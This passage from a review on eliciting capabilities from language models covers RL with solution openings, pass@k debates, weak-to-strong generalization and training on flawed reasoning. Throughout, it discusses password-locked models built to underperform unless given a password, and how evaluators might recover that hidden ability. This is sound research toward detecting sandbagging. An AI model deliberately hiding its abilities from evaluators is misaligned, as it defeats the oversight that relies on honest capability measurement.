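Amani and colleagues tested AdaBack on an artificial task designed so that ordinary training fails. The model receives 16 bits, x₁ to x₁₆. For each xᵢ, it writes a bit yᵢ, which can be either 0 or 1, and then a check bit zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ ⊕ yᵢ ⊕ xᵢ, where z₀ = 0 and ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. One wrong check bit makes the whole answer wrong, so guessing succeeds on average once in 65,536 attempts. After SFT on 1,024 examples, a small Llama model had learned only the format, and RL did not improve it. With AdaBack, the model learned the task in under 700 training steps.

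The gains on ordinary mathematics were much smaller. On the paired GSM8K problems, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 49.2% with AdaBack and 42.7% with SFT and RL. On MATH, it scored 19.1% and 17.7%, respectively. When the researchers rewrote the GSM8K problems in base 7, AdaBack scored slightly lower than SFT and RL (43.9% against 45.4%). AdaBack did not help where plain RL quickly solved nearly all the training problems.

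AdaBack needs a complete solution because it may have to start the model near the end. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained with only the opening of a solution. They collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model already trained to reason at length, had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they took the shortest opening of a human solution from which the model succeeded at least once. They then ran RL on the problem with and without the opening, and compared this with several alternatives.

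| Training on the hard problems | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, any of 16 attempts | HMMT 2025, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| RL without openings | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| RL with openings (POPE) | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
| SFT on full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |
| SFT on openings completed by the model | 5.1% | 24.5% | 30.1% |

The model trained on the hard problems in the table, so the last column is better evidence of a general improvement. It shows results on HMMT, a mathematics competition whose problems were not part of the training, and POPE scored about seven points higher there than plain RL. The openings helped more when the researchers mixed in 1,000 easier problems, as developers often do. With plain RL, training then concentrated on the easier problems, and the model solved only 2.2% of the hard ones in one attempt,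 compared with 14.0% with POPE.

SFT on correct human solutions made Qwen3-4B-Instruct worse at HMMT than no training at all. Qu and colleagues think copying the solutions disrupted the model because they were too unlike its own way of reasoning. RL after this SFT solved almost no more of the hard problems than RL alone. The locked model did benefit from Pythia-7B's answers, but it had been imitating Pythia-1B, so nearly anything would have been an improvement. Qwen3-4B-Instruct already reasoned well, and SFT replaced some of that reasoning with a style it could not use. Demonstrations before RL help when imitating them raises the success rate, which an evaluator can check by sampling from the model before and after SFT.

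It is less obvious why practice with the opening should help the model when the opening is missing. The model normally restates the opening in its own words, and Qu and colleagues infer that this teaches it to reach a similar point by itself. When they tested this explanation by telling the model to continue without repeating or rephrasing any of the opening, it did better on problems with an opening and worse on problems without one.

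For an evaluator, the most useful demonstrator here would be an expert who knows how to approach a problem but cannot finish it. POPE suits such an expert because its training uses only the opening of a solution. However, Qu and colleagues took their openings from finished, correct solutions, and used the model's successes to decide where to cut each solution. An expert who cannot finish a problem may also begin it badly, and the evaluator would still need a way to check the final answer.

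The openings can also come from a model. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled a Llama model with 8 billion parameters until it solved each hard problem once, then used the start of that solution as the opening. At a success rate of 0.1%, this takes 1,000 attempts on average. Even including the computation for this sampling, the method needed half as much computation to reach the same training reward as SFT on the same solutions followed by RL, and its final reward was about three times as high. Openings from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which has half as many parameters, brought similar gains. The trained model did not always follow the approach in the opening, and sometimes learned to reject a poor one. An opening written by a mediocre demonstrator may therefore do little harm if the model can abandon it.

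### Does reward reveal ability or create it?

An evaluator who sees a score jump after RL wants to know whether the model could already do the task. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that RL, as developers then used it, mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. They measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

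In a comparison on mathematics, programming and problems with images, models trained with RL did better than the original models on a single attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. In another run, RL raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

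An example shows how both can happen. Suppose the original model solves problem A on 20% of its attempts and problem B on 2%. After RL, it solves A on 90% of its attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

Lucky guesses could inflate the original model's score when it has hundreds of attempts. To check this, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of the 25. They also found that the trained model's solutions were quite likely under the original model, but they checked only two problems, so this adds little to the pass@k comparison. Training on a stronger model's solutions did increase the number of problems a model could solve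 in many attempts, which suggests that the limit comes from RL and not from the models.

Yue and colleagues left open whether more RL would eventually take a model past the original, and later work gives some reason to think it can. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model trained with RL in stages learned to completely solve an artificial family of puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies. The paper also cites ProRL, a method built on longer training runs, as having extended what a model could solve on letter puzzles where the original did poorly. These results count against the claim that RL can never add an ability, but they come from narrow families of puzzles, which a model can practise far more thoroughly than mathematics in general.

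Other replies give the model outside help. Amani and colleagues found that AdaBack raised pass@k on GSM8K above that of ordinary RL, even with many attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports gains with one attempt and with 256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems at the edge of what a model can solve, adds guidance from a teacher and then applies RL. Both results are compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues, who had already found that a model can learn new solutions from a teacher. The guidance may have supplied solutions that RL alone could not find.

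Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will probably fail 256 times in a row, so a later success may look like a new ability even though the model could already solve the problem occasionally. In Qu and colleagues' study, the model had failed each hard problem 128 times, but it solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts when the researchers tested it again before any training.

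Pass@k can also miss an ability entirely. A model locked to produce random tokens without a password would fail any practical number of attempts, even though it answers well as soon as it gets the password. A large gain from expert iteration is better evidence of prior ability if the training was short, because the model trains only on its own answers.

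## Weak-to-strong generalization and its link to locked models

Rewarding good answers works only when someone can recognise them. Burns and colleagues were interested in tasks where nobody can do this reliably, such as deciding whether a million lines of complicated code from a future model are safe to run. People could still label such code "safe" or "unsafe" to train the model, but many of the labels would be wrong. The hope is that a capable model trained on them would learn what its supervisors meant and ignore their mistakes.

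Greenblatt and colleagues say weak-to-strong generalization is probably why their locked models outscored Llama-7B. If they are right, findings about it can help an evaluator judge when weak demonstrations will bring out a hidden ability. How much those findings help depends on what causes the effect and on how similar weak-to-strong experiments are to locked-model experiments.

### A small model supervises a large one

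Nobody can yet practise supervising a model far more capable than people, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of human supervisors. They fine-tuned it on correct labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half. They then fine-tuned a larger model, the *student*, on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels and used its score as the ceiling. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family and had only been pretrained before the experiments. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

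Students outscored their supervisors for almost every pairing of sizes, but the margin depended heavily on the task.

The best results came from 22 language datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned each dataset into yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score 50%. Even with very weak supervisors, students closed more than 20% of the gap to the ceiling, and the largest students often closed more than half. The share rose with the size of both the supervisor and the student.

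The capabilities these tasks require may have been unusually easy to elicit. On seven of the datasets, the researchers also put five correctly labelled examples in the prompt. For the largest models, this often worked about as well as fine-tuning on correct labels. Those models therefore had little to learn from the weak labels beyond what the task was.

Recovering the gap was harder in chess. The student received the moves leading up to a puzzle from the website Lichess and had to give the best next move. It was trained on 50,000 puzzles labelled with the supervisor's top-ranked move. Students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, and more than 40% only when supervisor and student were closer in size. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered a smaller share, the opposite of the pattern on the language tasks.

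In chess, students with much weaker supervisors sometimes solved fewer puzzles after training than before it. The models' pretraining data included games between good players, and they could solve some puzzles without any fine-tuning. The gap recovered doesn't show this drop, because its baseline is the supervisor's score. Suppose the supervisor scores 10%, the ceiling is 80%, and training lowers the student from 40% to 25%. The gap recovered is (25 − 10) / (80 − 10), or 21%, although the student has lost more than a third of its original score. An evaluator should therefore test the model both before and after training on weak demonstrations, and take the higher score as the lower bound on its ability.

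Since small steps up in model size worked better on chess than large ones, Burns and colleagues tried *bootstrapping*. The small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a second intermediate model, and that model supervised the final student. This improved the chess results, especially for the largest students. In preliminary tests, it helped only a little on the language tasks.

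The third task, reward modelling, is the closest to how developers train chatbots. A reward model predicts which of two responses a person would prefer, and RL then uses its scores as the reward. Students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more than 20%, even with a supervisor not much smaller than themselves. Bootstrapping didn't help. Training the student beforehand on the text of the conversations, without revealing which responses people had preferred, raised the share of the gap recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even when the ceiling model had the same extra training. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned from that text what a good response looks like.

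In December 2023, Burns and colleagues took these results as evidence that ordinary training on human feedback "will likely scale poorly" to models more capable than people. The version published at the ICML conference in 2024 changes "will likely" to "may". The softer wording fits the evidence better, because the reward-modelling result comes from a single proprietary dataset and the language results were much more encouraging.

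### Rewarding the student for its own answers

Plain training on weak labels rewards the student for copying mistakes. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a second term to the loss, the *auxiliary confidence loss*, which rewards the student for becoming surer of the answer it already favours. For a yes-or-no question, let p be the student's probability of "yes", w the supervisor's probability of "yes", and s the student's own answer rounded to 1 or 0. The full loss is

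L = (1 − α) · CE(p, w) + α · CE(p, s).

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when p equals the number after the comma. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. The formula is equivalent to training the student towards a single blended target, (1 − α)w + αs.

Suppose the right answer is "no", the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 80%, and the student gives it 10%. Plain training pulls the student towards 80%, the wrong answer. With the blended target, the student's 10% is rounded to 0 and given weight α, which rose to 0.75 for the largest students. The target is then 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0, or 20%, so the student becomes slightly less sure but still answers "no".

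The same term would reinforce a wrong answer just as readily. Burns and colleagues started α at zero and raised it over the first fifth of training, so the student had some time to learn the task from the labels before its own answers carried much weight. They also set the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of each batch of questions counted as "yes". This assumes the evaluator knows how common each answer is, and it is practical only when there are few possible answers.

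With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the correct answers more often than with the labels it had trained on. For smaller students, the confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training.

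The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment, using a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise a Llama 3 model with 8 billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 language datasets where there was room for improvement. To widen the margin, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the student on data the student had relabeled, used simple classifiers on the student's internal activity to filter or replace labels, and tested three changes to the loss. Of these methods, only the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement.

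It beat plain training on 16 of the 21 datasets, but statistical tests on the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the improvement could be due to chance. Some of the five losses were presumably large compared with the wins. This is consistent with the jump to 80%, since Burns and colleagues also found little effect for models about this far apart in size. But the largest published gain in their study came from models that outsiders could not examine, and an evaluator with models of ordinary size should not expect a similar gain.

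### Which mistakes a student corrects

The confidence loss can only help if the student already leans towards the right answer on questions its supervisor gets wrong. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains when that should happen. It separates two possible effects, correcting the supervisor's wrong labels and doing well on examples the supervisor left unlabelled.

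Their example uses film reviews and a very crude supervisor, a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" appears more often, and gives no label otherwise. A horror fan's positive review that calls the monster "horrible" gets the wrong label.

Whether a student repeats this mistake depends on how it represents reviews. A student that only counts words can fit the rule perfectly by using only the counts of "incredible" and "horrible". It then makes all the rule's mistakes and has no basis for labeling reviews that contain neither word. Lang and colleagues instead gave their student representations from SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. The fan's review gets numbers similar to those of other enthusiastic reviews, most of which have correct labels, so the student cannot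 easily learn the wrong label for it without also getting many similar reviews wrong.

Lang and colleagues tested this on real reviews from the film site IMDb. The student's error rates are the worst of five training runs.

| True sentiment | Did the rule give a label? | Rule's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Yes | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | Yes | 33% | 35% |
| Negative | No | – | 16% |
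| Positive | No | – | 29% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes on negative reviews but made no net correction on positive ones. It also did far better than guessing on reviews the rule had not labelled. Lang and colleagues' theory matches this pattern. They used paraphrases to estimate how closely the correctly and wrongly labelled reviews were connected, and found a much closer connection among the negative reviews. Given these estimates, their theorem limits the student's error to at most 5% on labelled negative reviews, well below the rule's 11%. On positive reviews the limit is 37%, which is above the rule's own error, so the theorem does not guarantee any correction there.

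The theorem assumes that the supervisor is wrong on fewer than half of the labelled examples in each class, and that the student gives most examples the same answer as their close neighbours. The first assumption rules out many of the demonstrations an evaluator would have to use. If a demonstrator fails most problems of some kind, most of the student's labels for those problems are wrong, so the student can't recover the correct answers by following the majority.

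How much a student can correct depends on the pattern of its supervisor's errors as well as the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose two supervisors each label 80% of reviews correctly. The reviews come in groups of 25 with much the same meaning, and the student gives every review in a group the same label. The first supervisor's errors fall at random, so about five labels in each group are wrong. Wrong labels form the majority in fewer than one group in 1,000, and a student that learns the majority label scores over 99.9%. The second supervisor mislabels all enthusiastic horror reviews, which make up 20% of the total. All 25 labels in each of those groups are wrong, so the student learns them and scores 80%, and more data of the same kind would not help.

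Burns and colleagues found the same contrast in an artificial experiment on science questions. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of a pretrained model, giving the supervisor only part of this activity and the student all of it. This guaranteed that the student could reproduce the supervisor's answers, and it hardly improved on them. They then randomly flipped some correct labels until the labels were exactly as accurate as the supervisor's. A student trained on these became far more accurate than the labels were. When they added random flips to a supervisor's labels, the student reached roughly the supervisor's original accuracy, because it filtered out the random errors but still learned the systematic ones.

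Burns and colleagues tried leaving out the labels most likely to be wrong, training only on the 5% to 20% of examples in each class about which the supervisor was most confident. This helped when the labels were only around 60% accurate, but the benefit was gone at 70% to 80% accuracy.

Students also generalize less well to cases harder than the labelled ones. In another chess experiment, Burns and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions to easy puzzles. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than without training, or slightly worse. Easy and hard puzzles may be too different for the student to treat them alike. The limit is not universal, since large models trained only on easy examples often did well on the language tasks. Still, when demonstrators can manage only the easy part of a task, the model's score on the hard part may not reflect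 its full ability.

### How disagreement limits the gain

If a student improves by failing to copy errors, the size of its improvement should be related to how much it disagrees with its supervisor. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a version of this for tasks where the answer is a number:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement between student and supervisor.

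They measure all three quantities with KL divergence, a standard way to quantify how far one probability distribution is from another. Their proof extends a 2024 proof by Charikar and colleagues that used squared distance, which is easier to picture.

In a simplified example, each possible set of predictions is a point on a plane, and the student can only reach points on the horizontal axis. The truth is at (0, 0) and the supervisor's labels are at (3, 4). Training moves the student to the point on the axis nearest to the labels, which is (3, 0). In squared distance, the supervisor's error is 3² + 4² = 25, the student's error is 3² = 9, and the disagreement between them is 4² = 16. The student's error is therefore lower than the supervisor's by the amount they disagree. This happens because the student cannot reproduce the vertical part of the supervisor's error, so only the horizontal part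 remains.

The guarantee assumes that the student can represent the truth, although a second theorem relaxes this but adds error terms. It also assumes that a blend of any two functions the student can learn is learnable. This holds when training adjusts only the model's last layer, but may not hold when training adjusts every weight, as it usually does in elicitation. Finally, the guarantee assumes that the student reaches the best possible fit to the labels.

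Without these assumptions, disagreement with the supervisor doesn't show that the student has improved. A student confused by training will also disagree, as will a locked model that still gives its own weak answers. For classification tasks, Yao and colleagues prove only that the amount of disagreement limits how much the student's error can differ from the supervisor's, in either direction. A student that closely matches its supervisor therefore can't be much better, but one that often disagrees may be better or worse.

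This puts the training objective at odds with its purpose, because training on weak labels works by reducing the student's disagreement with them. Yao and colleagues tested the effect of longer training on small Pythia and GPT-2 models that had to pick the less harmful of two responses. With more passes through the data, the students' accuracy fell towards their supervisors', and the largest GPT-2 model ended up below its supervisor's score of about 91%. This is what should happen if students gain mainly because their supervisors' errors are hard to copy.

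Burns and colleagues saw the decline too, sometimes before the student had finished one pass through its training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. Finding that moment requires correct labels, and stopping when the student best matched the supervisor's labels on held-out examples gave only about a third of the improvement.

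A student model can copy its supervisor's errors and still retain the correct information. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier on each student's internal activity. The classifier averaged 72% accuracy for students that had never been fine-tuned and 78% for students fine-tuned on weak labels, clearly better than the latter students' own answers. Fine-tuning on weak labels had made the right answer easier to read from the model's internal activity, even where the model's output was wrong. An evaluator who can obtain some reliable labels may therefore learn more by examining the trained model's internal activity than by scoring its answers.

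### Is unlocking the same effect?

The locked models' results fit the definition of weak-to-strong generalization, since the models ended up more accurate than the weak answers they trained on. But the term helps explain the results only if the cause is also the same in both experiments, which differ in ways that could matter.

| | Burns and colleagues | Greenblatt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the student learns to produce | A yes-or-no label, a preference or one chess move | A full written answer, except on MMLU |
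| Can the evaluator mark answers? | Assumed impossible | Assumed possible in the RL experiments only |
| Student's earlier training | Pretraining only | Fine-tuning to answer like a weaker model |
| Practice at strong behaviour | None on purpose | Eight passes through strong answers, with the password |

The difference between labels and full answers limits the theory more than it limits the basic finding. A yes-or-no label can be wrong in only one way, while a written solution can be wrong in many and also teaches the student a style and a method. The confidence loss needs a short list of possible answers, and Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns fixed labels, so neither applies directly to a program or a mathematical proof. Chess, with its many possible moves, is the closest of Burns and colleagues' tasks to a written answer, and the results were worse there than on the yes-or-no questions.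 Among the locked tasks, the theory applies best to MMLU, where the model answers with a single letter.

An evaluator's ability to mark answers matters more for choosing a method than for comparing the locked models with Burns and colleagues' students. The locked models received no marks while training on Llama-7B's answers, and neither did the students. But an evaluator who can mark answers would do better to train with reward, which recovered most of the locked models' hidden accuracy at programming. The weak-to-strong results are most useful for tasks on which nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one.

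The lock is a more serious difference. Burns and colleagues' students had not been trained to give weak answers before the experiment began. A locked model has learned to give them when the password is absent, and may do so with high confidence. If so, the confidence loss would probably reinforce the weak answers. It could work only if the early part of training, before α rises, had already partly unlocked the model. The recovery of nearly 80% therefore can't be used to predict how well the same method would work on a model that is underperforming.

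Practice has the opposite effect. A locked model has recently rehearsed good answers to problems of the same kind, so it has a strong policy ready for training to switch on. The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had at most seen similar questions in their pretraining text. Burns and colleagues consider even that exposure a reason for caution, since a future model's most advanced abilities may never have appeared in any text it read. They offer one piece of evidence that such abilities can still be elicited. They labeled photographs with AlexNet, an old image classifier, and used those labels to train simple classifiers on two newer vision models that had been pretrained without any labels. AlexNet's accuracy was 56.6%, and the two students reached 60.7% and 64.2%, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap. However, these vision models weren't hiding anything, so the result is weak evidence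 about a model that has learned to underperform.

The sizes of the gains in the two studies can't be compared, because the lock should make recovery harder and the rehearsal should make it easier. Even if both studies recovered a similar share of the performance gap, that could be a coincidence. How recovery changes with the demonstrations is more likely to carry over from one study to the other.

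The clearest link is that the student gains less over its supervisor when the supervisor is easier to imitate. Burns and colleagues added a sentence to every prompt that gave away the supervisor's label, which made copying trivial. The share of the gap recovered fell from around 20% to 0.2% with plain training, and from around 80% to about 5% with the confidence loss. In Greenblatt and colleagues' adversarial lock, the model had already learned to imitate the demonstrator, and it too ended up closer to the demonstrator's accuracy. One method puts the answer in the prompt and the other trains an imitation into the model, yet both reduced the advantage over the demonstrator. This is good evidence that, in both settings, much of the advantage comes from errors the student finds hard to copy.

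The locked models showed very little of the early peak and decline that Burns and colleagues saw. Burns and colleagues found the decline when the student was much larger than its supervisor, while students closer in size usually kept improving throughout training. Llama-7B has as many parameters as the locked models, so a small peak is roughly what those results would predict. An evaluator whose demonstrator is far less capable than the model should expect a larger decline and test the model at several points during training.

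Human demonstrators may be harder to surpass than the small models that supervised the student models in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Language models learn from a great deal of human writing, including people's typical mistakes, but the students' pretraining didn't specifically teach them to imitate a smaller model. The researchers warn that this may make their results too optimistic. They suggest repeating the experiment with children of about eight or nine as supervisors, and in the 2024 version they propose using adults who label subjects outside their expertise. The second proposal is close to an evaluator's situation when the best available people can't do the task well.

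## Strong models trained on weak or wrong reasoning

The method shown in a written solution could matter a great deal to a model that isn't hiding any ability but hasn't been trained to reason at length. Reasoning at length means working through a problem in many steps, checking the results and backing up when an approach fails. Without this training, a model may get a problem wrong after a few lines even when it has learned the mathematics needed. Researchers have trained such models on long solutions by smaller models, and on solutions that all end in a wrong answer. The models usually improved, often by a lot.

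### Small demonstrators, larger students

In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used students with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The demonstrators were smaller Qwen2.5 models that other researchers had already trained with RL on mathematics. Each demonstrator wrote one solution to every problem at difficulty levels 3 to 5 in the MATH training set (the paper does not give the total). Some students were trained with SFT on all the solutions, and others only on those with a correct final answer.

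The table shows scores on 500 test problems from MATH, with the same student after RL for comparison.

| Student | Demonstrator | Demonstrator's score | Student before training | After all solutions | After correct solutions only | After RL instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 0.5B | 32.2% | 60.2% | 52.0% | 69.2% | 80.2% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 59.0% | 60.2% | 71.2% | 79.0% | 80.2% |
| 14B | 1.5B | 59.0% | 62.2% | 70.2% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

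With the 1.5B demonstrator, both students finished well above the demonstrator's score and their own starting scores. The paper's headline figure, 94% of the gap recovered, comes from training the 7B student only on correct solutions, which requires an answer key; without one, the figure is 58%.

Training on the 0.5B demonstrator's unfiltered solutions made the student worse. The gap recovered is still 41%, but that metric doesn't reflect this kind of drop. Long solutions therefore don't always improve the student, and filtering with an answer key matters most when the demonstrator is very weak.

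Yuan and colleagues also trained the 7B student on LIMO, a collection of high-quality solutions. The student reached 70.4%, about the same as when it was trained on the 1.5B model's unfiltered solutions.

Some of the improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, the 7B student scored 14% on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions on which guessing would score 25%. Many of its answers must have been unusable, perhaps because they didn't end with a choice. After training on the 1.5B model's solutions, it scored 32%, and part of that rise may come from learning to state a clear final answer.

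### Demonstrators that had already learned to reason

These demonstrators were smaller than the students they taught, but not always less capable. The 7B demonstrator scored 77.8% on MATH, while the 14B student it taught scored 62.2% before training. Even the 1.5B demonstrator outscored the untrained 7B student on two of the five benchmarks. All the demonstrators had also been trained with RL that rewarded correct answers to MATH training problems. The method therefore still relies on RL, but applies it to a small model and then trains a larger one on the small model's demonstrations.

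Yuan and colleagues also replaced the RL-trained demonstrators with plain ones. The 7B student reached 67.2% on MATH with a plain 32B demonstrator, compared with 71.2% with the RL-trained 1.5B one. On AMC, a 40-question competition, the plain 32B model scored higher than the 1.5B model (42.5% against 27.5%), but its solutions left the student at 40%, where it started. The 1.5B model's solutions raised the student to 52.5%. Larger plain demonstrators were no more useful than smaller ones.

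How a demonstrator works through a problem can thus matter more than how often it gets the answer right. An evaluator shouldn't expect similar gains from a person or model that doesn't write out and check its steps. Llama-7B, whose answers fell short with the locked models, had no such RL training either.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) offers some evidence that an RL-trained demonstrator isn't essential. The student writes its own answers, and the method sets a target for each next token by combining the scores that different models give it:

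target score = student's original score + (larger weak model's score − smaller weak model's score).

The two weak models can be plain pretrained models of different sizes. The student learns from how the larger model differs from the smaller one, without copying either. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that students improved in this setting even though both models were weaker than the students. However, subtracting one model from the other may cancel errors they share, which SFT on the larger model's solutions would not do.

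### What a student can learn from a wrong solution

Yuan and colleagues also trained students only on solutions with wrong answers. This raised the 7B student's average over five benchmarks from 30.7% to 43.8%, about 65% of the improvement from training only on correct solutions, which raised it to 50.8%. For the two larger students, taught by larger demonstrators, the share was just over 80%. These shares are rough because each problem had only one solution, so the correct and wrong sets cover different problems, and the wrong set probably contains more of the hard ones.

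One of the 1.5B model's solutions shows what there is to learn. The problem asks for the last digit of the number of sequences A₁, …, Aₙ, where n is at most 10, every Aᵢ is a set of numbers from 1 to 10, and each set contains the one before it. The demonstrator reasons that each of the ten numbers can appear in anywhere from none to all n of the sets. That gives n + 1 options per number and (n + 1)¹⁰ sequences of length n, so the total is

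2¹⁰ + 3¹⁰ + 4¹⁰ + 5¹⁰ + … + 11¹⁰.

It then writes down the last digit of each term as 4, 9, 6, 0, 6, 9, 4, 1, 0 and 1, adds them to get 40, and answers 0. The fourth digit is wrong, since 5¹⁰ ends in 5, not 0. The digits should add to 45, and the right answer is 5.

SFT on this solution would train a student to write the wrong digit, the wrong sum and the wrong answer. It would also train the student on several hundred correct tokens, including the steps of turning the problem into independent choices, treating each length separately and keeping only last digits. Unlike the false claim that 5¹⁰ ends in 0, these steps are useful in many other problems. The false claim also conflicts with arithmetic the student saw throughout pretraining.

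Before training, the student wrote a short solution that gave each number three options whatever the length of the sequence, and answered 9. After training on the weak model's solutions, it had clearly picked up their way of working. It wrote three times as much, went through the lengths one by one and gave the correct answer, 5. Yuan and colleagues present this as a student correcting its teacher's slip, but the student made a new mistake, allowing n options per number instead of n + 1. It therefore added up 1¹⁰ to 10¹⁰ instead of 2¹⁰ to 11¹⁰, and got the right last digit by luck, because 1¹⁰ and 11¹⁰ both end in 1.

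A larger comparison gives better evidence that students don't absorb the wrong answers. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which produced 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 wrong ones. They trained one copy of each student on the correct solutions and another on the wrong ones. The table gives average scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

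| Student | Before | After correct solutions | After wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1% | 42.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1% | 39.2% | 38.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5% | 29.2% | 26.7% |

Yu and colleagues then tested students on the training problems. Qwen3-4B-Base's score rose from about 13% to 34.6% on problems for which its training data contained only wrong answers. If it had memorised those answers, its score would have fallen towards zero.

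They also looked for gains that new mathematical knowledge could not easily explain. They trained an 8B student on solutions to 444 problems that it already solved at least seven times out of eight. The student improved about as much as it did when trained on solutions to 3,000 randomly chosen problems.

### Random digits and disordered steps

If the student model supplies the knowledge, corrupting the facts in a demonstration should matter less than corrupting the structure of its reasoning. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) altered each separately. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on demonstrations made from 4,618 correct mathematics solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built to reason at length. QwQ is a strong demonstrator, so any weakness in the demonstrations came from these alterations.

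Each solution has a long exploratory part followed by a tidy write-up. Li and colleagues changed the steps only in the exploratory part. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 54.2% |
| Correct and unaltered | 66.3% |
| Wrong final answers (a separate set of the same size) | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
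| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All exploratory steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All exploratory steps deleted | 49.5% |
| All exploratory steps swapped for steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the untrained model, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Training on solutions with wrong answers lowered the average by about three points, mostly because of three questions on AIME 2024, which has only 30. Shuffling the steps removed most of the benefit of training. The student trained on shuffled steps still wrote long answers full of phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", so length and vocabulary alone don't produce good reasoning. More than 92% of its answers opened with such a phrase, before there was anything to reconsider. Removing every sentence with such a phrase from correct solutions did much less harm, leaving the average at 63.0%.

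Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a solution matters but the content of its steps hardly does. Their results support the claim about structure better than the claim about content. Suppose each replaced digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9. With 70% of digits replaced, the right digit still appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%, so the right one remains the best guess. With all digits replaced, every digit is equally common and the student learns to write numbers at random. The drop from 62.0% to 2.7% fits this explanation. It suggests that students can filter out random errors, as Burns and colleagues found with randomly flipped labels, but it provides little evidence about errors that follow a pattern.

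Shuffled steps still leave a pattern that a student can learn, because every solution jumps around in a similar way. Swapping in steps from other problems damages the content as well as the order, since a geometry solution may end up with a step about counting. The controls therefore can't show that structure matters more than content for equal amounts of damage.

The deleted steps are more informative for an evaluator. Deleting them left a correct and tidy solution, but training on it made the student worse than no training. Li and colleagues saw the same with short solutions from a public dataset, which lowered the student's MATH score from 84.8% to 70.4%. An expert who supplies only polished solutions could be a worse demonstrator than a less able person who writes out the working, including false starts.

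How much a student gains also depends on what it could already do. Li and colleagues trained eight models on 17,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and seven improved noticeably. On OlympiadBench, a set of harder competition problems, the trained models did about as well in one attempt as the untrained ones did with the best of 2 to 16 attempts. The eighth model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained little from training, and beforehand it had solved under 10% of these problems even with eight attempts. An evaluator who can mark answers could roughly estimate how much such training will help by having the untrained model attempt each problem several times.

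### When wrong content does harm

The wrong solutions discussed so far came from models that were mostly competent at the task. Yu and colleagues note that many of their wrong solutions were nearly correct. In one, the demonstrator recognizes that almost all the factors in a long product cancel, but starts counting from 2 instead of 1.

Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, trained a 2B Gemma student on mixtures that included much worse solutions. They prompted Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these with correct solutions by the same model.

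| Training solutions | Student's score on MATH |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| All correct answers | 23% |
| All wrong answers, not deliberately flawed | 19% |
| 25% completely flawed | 18% |
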